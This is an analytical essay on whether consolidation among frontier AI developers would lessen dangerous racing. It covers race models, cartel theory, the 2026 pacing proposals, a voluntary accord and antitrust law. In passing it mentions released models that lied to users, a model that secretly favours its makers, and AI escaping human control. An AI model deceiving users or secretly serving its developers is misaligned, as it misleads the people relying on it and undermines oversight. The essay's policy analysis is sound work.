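Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

Score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety level matters after that. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much each team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

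The maximum µ sets how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 1, a team with no skill could match the best possible team by dropping every precaution while the other team kept all of its own. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution would close only a tenth of that gap.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s minus the leader's lead. Winning like that would be worth slightly less than s − lead to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up stays back as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which gives:

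Leader's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With e at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. Anthropic's policy since February 2026 follows a similar logic, because the company would no longer pause without a significant lead.

When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, n teams divide that range into n + 1 gaps of the same average size. The leader's expected lead is therefore 1/(n + 1), or about 0.14 for six teams and 0.25 for three. The formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive for this case, which holds when µ is no larger than e, agrees:

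Chance of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × (n + 1))

With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 86% for six teams and 75% for three. These numbers are so high because the example assumes that recklessness can make up for any lack of skill and that teams hate losing as much as they hate disaster, so they aren't forecasts. Comparing them is more useful and suggests that a shakeout wouldn't change much. Going from five American programmes to four, the central estimate for Scenario C, lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 80%. If only two were left, it would be 67%. With the Chinese developers included, going from 13 to 10 lowers it from 93% to 91%.

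With six teams, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 86% to 72%, a bigger improvement than halving the number of teams. A funding squeeze could raise or lower enmity. A company that will go bankrupt unless it has the best model has a lot to lose if a rival wins. Google has less to lose, since it has other businesses and owns a large stake in Anthropic.

### When an extra team raises the danger

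The effect of an extra team depends on what the teams know. The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, three teams | µ = 1, six teams | µ = 4, three teams | µ = 4, six teams | µ = 12, three teams | µ = 12, six teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 67% | 83% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 75% | 86% | 11% | 43% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
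| Every team's capability | 75% | 86% | 32% | 50% | 12% | 22% |

If every team's capability is public, adding a team always raises the danger. If nobody knows any team's capability, adding a team also raises the danger, unless µ is at least e times the new number of teams. In that case, every team chooses complete safety.

An extra team can lower the danger only when each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. In that case weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. But extra competition also makes every team cut its precautions, and this outweighs the benefit unless skill matters far more than cutting corners. With e at 1, six teams are safer than three only if µ is above about 10. At that point the chance of disaster is below 1% with either three or six teams, so this exception is a poor argument for keeping more developers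 in the race.

Frontier AI is closest to the public case, because anyone can test a released model. But developers know much less about what their rivals are using internally.

### Which developer drops out

With five teams and public capabilities, the leader is ahead by one-sixth on average. If the runner-up leaves, the average lead doubles to one-third. If any other team leaves, including the leader, the average lead stays at one-sixth. Losing a team therefore helps only if that team was in second place.

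The next table shows this for five developers with capabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, again with e at 1. The last two rows assume that the failed company's chips and researchers raise the buyer's capability by the amount shown.

| What happens | Leader's lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 0.1 | 90% |
| One of the three weakest leaves | 0.1 | 90% |
| The leader leaves | 0.2 | 80% |
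| The runner-up leaves | 0.3 | 70% |
| The runner-up leaves and the leader buys its assets (0.9 to 1.0) | 0.4 | 60% |
| The runner-up leaves and third place buys its assets (0.6 to 0.85) | 0.05 | 95% |

A sale to the developer in third place can therefore make the race more dangerous than it was before any developer failed. Merger law makes that sale more likely, since regulators would object most to a purchase by the leader. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but their model treats a merger only as a reduction in the number of teams, so it leaves out the case where two teams far behind the leader combine and become a close rival.

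Scenario C would probably remove OpenAI and xAI. The estimate that four American programmes would remain assumes that Microsoft takes OpenAI's place. xAI was already behind, so its departure would barely change the leader's margin. OpenAI is a much closer rival to Anthropic, but its departure would widen the margin only if Google was further back than OpenAI. The effect would be even smaller if Microsoft carried on with OpenAI's models and staff, because the leader would then face almost the same competitor.

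### Luck, secrecy and rivals that won't give up

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two countries and added luck. Their model has a number m, called decisiveness, that sets how reliably a better performance wins:

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

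A country that is 0.1 ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 2 and 88% if m is 20. Cutting corners helps less when luck matters more, so less decisive races are usually safer. The atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Once American officials could forecast how long the work would take, they spent far more on speed and relatively less on safety. If AI developers become more confident that more computing will produce better models, the same model predicts that they will race harder, regardless of how many there are.

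Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that knowing a rival's capability can help or hurt, because countries compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut corners when they learn they are close. Secrecy is usually more dangerous, except in very decisive races. In the late 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The United States thought it was behind and built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. OpenAI's published measure of its models' progress could therefore calm a rival that is far ahead or far behind, but alarm one that is level with it.

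Stragglers matter more in one version of this model, in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. Each country then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both become less careful. If the two contribute equally to overall safety, e is 0.9 and neither knows its capability, both choose a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's precautions counted. This version probably fits AI better than the original, because developers release many models before anyone could be said to have won, and a company in fifth place can cause an accident.

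A large lead may also fail to calm a hostile rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, holds back a risky technology until it has caught up. But when hostility is high, a bigger gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that research. This caveat applies more to the United States and China than to two companies in California.

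Experiments with people also suggest that laggards keep racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they responded to what their opponent had just done. In the game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes and extends to more than two companies, a safe move takes a company forward one step and an unsafe move takes it one and a half. An unsafe move also earns 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other company does, but adds to the risk of a setback if the company wins. The setback harms only the company that took the risk, so the game leaves out the shared disaster that makes the real race worrying. Still, if real developers behave like these players, a shakeout that left one company far ahead could make the others more reckless.

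Most recent theoretical models still have only two players, so they can't show what happens when five developers become three. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies two identical competitors and acknowledges that the real race may have many more. Two-player models do show that two developers can end up in a dangerous race, but don't always. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races has a safety level of 0.85. If we read that as an 85% chance of avoiding disaster, racing is worthwhile only if it improves the odds of winning enough to make up for the 15% chance of disaster.

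If two evenly matched countries care only about winning safely and both pause, each has a 50% chance of doing so. When the outcome is very uncertain (0.5 on the paper's scale), a country that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning to 57% but lowers its chance of winning safely to 49%, so pausing is in its own interest. When the outcome is much more predictable (0.1), racing raises its chance of winning safely to about 70%, so it races.

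*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two other models from the same year. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts spending towards speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms race forever if the shared risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. So if only Google and Anthropic were left and both thought the danger was small, we shouldn't expect them to slow down just because there were two of them.

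### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers the extreme case, in which the United States merges its developers into one project or closes all but the leader. They conclude that the overall effect is very unclear but probably bad, mainly because a single project would concentrate too much power.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. Hadshar and Davidson think this would help less than it seems to, because regulation could also restrain several competing projects. Competition can also make developers safer if they examine one another's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

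Consolidation could ease or intensify the race with China. A government-backed merger that pooled American computing might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large government-backed project might be slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it hard to stop when pausing mattered most. A shakeout would probably provoke China less than a government merger, because nobody would have planned it, but it also wouldn't pool all the computing.

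Security is also hard to predict. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but thieves would try harder to break in. It might employ more people than the separate companies had, and any employee could leak its secrets.

### The case for fewer gambles

The strongest reply to Hadshar and Davidson came from a commenter in the online discussion of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*. The commenter compared building a very powerful AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. The commenter thinks one bad draw could outweigh several good ones, because destroying or threatening people is easier than protecting them.

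If each project had an independent 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 23% with five projects, 19% with four, and about 10% with two. By this argument, losing a careless straggler helps as much as losing a careless runner-up. The commenter made a similar point about theft. If a thief had a 50% chance of stealing one central project's model, but a 33% chance at each of three separate companies, splitting the work among the three would raise the chance of at least one theft to 70%.

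These calculations probably overstate the benefit of a shakeout. Developers use similar methods, so their failures wouldn't be independent, and if one method is dangerous, a single company using it could be enough to cause a failure. The number of chances for failure also depends on how many powerful models the survivors train. If two companies each train twice as many models as before, there are as many chances for failure as there were with four companies.

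A defender of the original analysis, who apparently co-wrote it, answered that one careful developer might save the rest by finding and sharing a reliable way to make AI safe, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous behaviour. The defender argued that with five projects, it is more likely that one of them does this. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors, and said that the previous year had brought no race to the top on safety. Safety frameworks have spread since 2023, which gives the defender some support, but the four higher-rated companies have weakened their pause pledges, which supports the commenter.

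The two sides later moved closer together. The defender became more worried about racing after companies released models that plainly lied to users and many customers used them anyway. The defender still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. Another reply from the paper's side estimated that the US government could provide very strong security for two to five projects. Scenario C would leave a number of developers in that range, though a squeeze wouldn't make the government provide the security.

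### Who gains the power

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would have nobody to keep it in check. Competitors have the expertise to notice if a developer is hiding something, such as a model that secretly favours its makers, and a good reason to expose it. Competition also gives each developer a reason to sell its best models, since customers can otherwise go elsewhere. A company without rivals could keep its best system for itself and sell weaker ones at high prices. If it also worked closely with the government, a small group could use that system to seize power, perhaps permanently.

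The authors suggest limiting a single project to training and safety-testing a basic model, which many companies could then adapt and sell. But they doubt that rules alone would restrain a project once it became very powerful. They admit that their conclusion depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less risk-taking. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project shared among countries, which could reduce racing between countries as well as within them.

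A shakeout would have the same drawback in a milder form. If four American developers were left, customers could still switch and several companies could still check one another's claims. If only Google and Anthropic were left, each would have a single American rival of similar ability. Google also owns part of Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it might be slow to expose a problem there. Nine people, Google's two founders and Anthropic's seven, would hold most of the votes at both companies.

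## Would fewer developers find it easier to agree to slow down?

Fewer developers would probably find it a little easier to agree to slow down, because each would have fewer rivals to watch and more to lose if the agreement broke down. But a shakeout would remove none of the main obstacles that existed in 2026. Leaders at four of the five main American developers supported pacing, which means deliberately slowing the training or release of more capable models so that safety work can catch up. However, they disagreed about what to slow and had no reliable way to check on one another. The president opposed the idea, and a joint slowdown might have been illegal.

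### Why small groups cooperate more easily

Economists have mostly studied this problem in cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. Every member gains if they all keep the agreement, but each would gain more by breaking it while the others kept it.

Suppose n identical companies sell the same product at an agreed price and together make a profit of 1 in each period, so each gets 1/n. A company that cuts its price slightly wins every customer and takes the whole profit, but only once. From the next period on, the others cut their prices too and nobody makes any profit. Let d be how much a company values next period's profit compared with this period's. If d is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. Keeping the agreement is then worth:

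(1/n) × (1 + d + d² + …) = (1/n) ÷ (1 − d)

Cheating is worth 1, so the company keeps the agreement as long as:

d ≥ 1 − 1/n

The minimum d each company needs falls from 0.83 in a group of six to 0.67 in a group of three, because cheating multiplies a company's profit for one period by six in the larger group and only by three in the smaller one. Going from five American programmes to four lowers the minimum from 0.80 to 0.75.

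A funding squeeze also lowers d for companies that might fail. If a company normally values the next period at 0.9 but has a 30% chance of failing before it arrives, its d falls to 0.63, which is too low to sustain an agreement even among three companies. An agreement would therefore be hardest to keep during the squeeze and easier once the weakest companies had left.

Real developers have unequal shares, and a company with a small share has more to gain from cheating. Each company's own share then replaces 1/n in the formula. With shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the smallest company needs a d of 0.95. If it left and the others grew in proportion, the requirement would fall to 0.89, compared with 0.93 if the second-largest left instead. So the exit of a straggler like xAI could help an agreement more than the exit of a close rival, the reverse of the race model's result.

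### What the experiments found

In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) tested the effect of group size by having people run imaginary companies in markets of two to five. In each round, everyone chose how much to produce. Producing less raised the price for the whole group, but each person could earn more by producing extra while the others held back.

Some pairs cooperated. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for companies that each act in their own interest. Groups of four or five never cooperated, and some produced almost as much as a fully competitive market would.

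Theory predicts a much smaller difference. When n companies choose quantities and punish cheating by returning to ordinary competition, the standard condition for an agreement to hold (with a straight-line demand curve) is d ≥ (n + 1)² ÷ (n² + 6n + 1). The minimum d is therefore 0.53 for two companies and 0.61 for four. Larger groups may also struggle because each member has to guess what several others intend.

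Oechssler, Roomets and Roth gave participants more time by running similar markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs gradually learned to cooperate, but no group of four ever did so permanently. The evidence comparing pairs with groups of three is less clear. According to the review in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, one study found more cooperation in pairs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when the participants were managers.

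If these results carry over to AI, losing one of five developers would hardly affect how easily the rest could agree to slow down, but a fall to two could make agreement much easier. Most of these experiments didn't let participants talk, though. Fonseca and Normann (2012) allowed it in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, and profits rose in groups of every size, with medium-sized groups gaining the most. Whether the law lets developers discuss a slowdown could therefore matter as much as the number of developers.

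### Where the comparison fails

A company that undercuts a cartel can't stop the others from cutting their own prices next month. A developer that breaks a slowdown might gain a lead that the others can't take back, especially if its new model helps to build the next one. Suppose the cheater keeps a share w of the industry's profit in every later period. The condition becomes:

d ≥ (1 − 1/n) ÷ (1 − w)

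If w is larger than 1/n, a developer that cheats permanently gets more than its fair share, so the agreement cannot last, however patient the developers are.

Cheating on a slowdown is also easier to hide. Customers notice a price cut at once, but a training run can last for months before anyone outside the company sees the model. If cheating stays hidden for k periods, each company needs a d of at least (1 − 1/n)^(1/k). The table shows how patient each company must be in these cases.

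| Companies | Basic condition | Cheating hidden for four periods | Cheater keeps 20% of later profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.96 | Impossible |

Six companies that detect cheating after one period need less patience to sustain an agreement than three companies that take four periods to detect it. Better verification could therefore help an agreement more than halving the number of developers. But if a cheater could keep more than half of all later profit, even two companies couldn't sustain an agreement.

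A slowdown is easier to keep than a cartel in one respect, because a developer that cheats also increases its own risk of a disaster. A developer that takes the danger seriously therefore has less reason to cheat.

### The attempt in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

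Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back would do little about Amodei's main worry, which is developers using their newest models internally to build better ones. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

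On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
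- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's main commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, don't limit how fast anyone may train or release models. The companies promised to meet to set safety standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* says the accord also has no deadlines or penalties, and argues that every signatory already had such controls and that the accord requires less than the companies had publicly demanded. So five competing developers could agree, but only on commitments that required them to change very little.

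Their actions diverged in the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next major training run and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. However, it had released two new models three weeks earlier. Google's releases broke no promise, since it had never agreed to a schedule.

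UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that, a few hours after Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Amodei wants a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. A developer could obey one rule while breaking the other, so even the two companies most willing to slow down would have to agree on what to measure.

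### Was the number of developers the obstacle?

Agreement depended more on which developers and politicians were involved than on how many. Removing Meta or xAI wouldn't have changed Trump's mind or settled whether to limit training, release or capability. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been the only developers, they might have made more progress, because both had already promised to admit evaluators. But Scenario C would more likely remove OpenAI and leave Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

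Microsoft didn't sign the September accord and would have to join any new agreement. Meta signed the accord, but Mark Zuckerberg hasn't offered to slow down. The four companies could therefore find it harder to agree than the current five, although the formula predicts the opposite.

If Google and Anthropic were the only survivors, they might be able to slow down without a formal agreement. Each could wait to see whether the other delayed its next model and then do the same, much as some pairs did in the experiments. But this would work only if both wanted to slow down and could detect each other's secret training.

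The politics in Washington may also change before the market does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Amodei now wants a law that would apply to every frontier developer, including those that wouldn't join voluntarily. Trump could veto such a law, but if it took effect, a single holdout couldn't prevent a slowdown, so the number of developers would matter much less.

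### How developers could check on one another

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement and compares them to supervisors who work inside some banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". An evaluator could see when a training run begins, what the newest internal models are working on, and whether the company keeps to its waiting period. The evaluator could then tell the other developers only whether the company had complied, without revealing its methods.

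Mowshowitz writes that developers, wanting to protect their intellectual property, aren't giving evaluators the full access an employee would have. Developers could therefore hide cheating. Evaluators also need to know where all of a company's computing hardware is, because they can't rule out a secret training run if they see only one of its data centres.

Anthropic's delay shows why outside checks matter. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to begin training. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in the share-sale filing would carry legal risk. That is useful evidence of a delay, but a competitor would need more before delaying its own training.

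A large training run is easier to detect than ordinary research because it keeps many thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. The companies that rent machines to Anthropic could probably notice one. Google builds many of its own chips and data centres, so outsiders would have to rely on what Google let them see. Smaller experiments would be harder to spot, and Anthropic's delay doesn't cover them.

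How quickly developers can detect cheating also matters. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the others took three months to discover a secret training run, the cheater could have gained a lead as large as the gap between today's leaders.

### Does competition law allow a joint slowdown?

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as cartels that limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

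An agreement to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers could reply that they would still compete on price and quality and would limit only specific hazards, but a shared limit on progress looks uncomfortably similar to the engineers' ban.

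The table gives a rough guide to US law. The details of any real arrangement could change the answer.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One developer delays on its own | Generally legal |
| Developers share technical warnings about threats | Usually legal |
| Developers agree on safety tests | Depends on benefits and harms |
| Developers agree on training or release dates | High legal risk |
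| Developers jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Generally protected |

Developers can be sued for coordinating even if they haven't signed an agreement. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, a plaintiff had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public support for the same idea doesn't prove that the companies' chief executives agreed to act on it. But a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses, so even a weak claim might make companies careful about what they discuss.

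*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that this fear could deter useful cooperation and that the United States should adapt its policy. By October 2026, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The title quotes Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects the companies want regulation and an exemption to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

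Other officials think existing law already allows enough cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety work needs no exemption. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern and pointed to a 2014 statement that allows companies to share information about cyberattacks. But that statement covers technical warnings and doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development.

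Companies have a few narrower options. They can ask the Justice Department to review a planned arrangement before they start, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research by making courts weigh its benefits, and it can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses. But Congress wrote it for companies that do research together, so it is a poor fit for an agreement to do less research. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but a president who opposed a slowdown would be unlikely to use it that way.

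European law is even more explicit, because Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that "limit or control" technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. AI developers would argue that their agreement, unlike the carmakers', held back something dangerous.

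The treaty allows an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions, and leaves real competition in the market. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement by nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because customers would save on electricity. A short delay for safety tests might qualify if developers could show similar benefits to customers. An open-ended limit on progress would have more trouble meeting the conditions, especially the last.

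Having fewer developers could therefore make a slowdown easier to negotiate but harder to defend in court. If one of five developers stayed outside the agreement, customers could still turn to it, but if only two were left and both joined, customers would have to find a cheaper or less capable alternative.

### OpenAI's promise to help a safer project

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

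In the race model, this promise would be one of the most useful a runner-up could make, because the leader could slow down without fear of being overtaken. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to building AGI, and the charter gives rivals no obvious way to enforce the promise.

The promise probably no longer has much force. OpenAI appears never to have acted on it. In 2026 Anthropic had higher safety ratings than OpenAI and was growing quickly, yet OpenAI cut prices to win business customers and tried to raise billions for more computing. This may not break the promise, since OpenAI could reasonably say that no rival has met the conditions, but it gives competitors little reason to rely on it.

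A funding squeeze might make OpenAI more willing to stop competing but less able to choose whom to help. Its creditors could object if it gave away valuable technology, and Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models whatever OpenAI decided. Under competition law, OpenAI can generally stop training on its own, but an agreement with Anthropic to leave the market would invite the same objections as a joint slowdown.

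### Chinese and open-weight developers

The companies in these talks are all American. Amodei welcomed a new US–China hotline for AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't limit how fast either country trains its models. China's state-run Global Times called his first proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. If the Chinese developers joined, the agreement would need 13 members today or about ten after Scenario C, so Scenario C would lower the basic condition only from 0.92 to 0.90.

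If they stay outside, the American lead sets a limit on any slowdown. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. Suppose American progress slows to a fraction r of its normal speed while Chinese progress continues as before. China catches up after:

Months until China catches up = lead in months ÷ (1 − r)

If American developers slowed to half speed, China would catch up in 12–24 months. The Americans would normally make the same progress in 6–12 months, so they would gain only 6–12 months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would make the agreement last longer, but the total time gained before China caught up would still equal the American lead. Amodei thinks an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and an American agreement alone would provide a year at most.

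The real limit may be looser because Chinese developers learn from American models, so slower American progress could slow them too. Mowshowitz doubts that China would push far beyond the American frontier alone. Amodei also wants stricter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft and against rivals training on Claude's answers. These measures could lengthen the American lead, but they might also make China less willing to join an agreement later.

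Open-weight models also create a commercial problem for an agreement to slow down. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and customers could switch to open-weight models if closed ones stopped improving. Developers in the agreement would then lose sales to companies outside it, and those short of money would feel the loss first.

Having fewer American developers wouldn't lengthen the lead over China. A funding squeeze could even shorten it, because OpenAI and xAI depend more on outside money than China's largest developers do. If the squeeze slowed American training more than Chinese training, the survivors would have less time to gain from a slowdown when they were ready to negotiate one.
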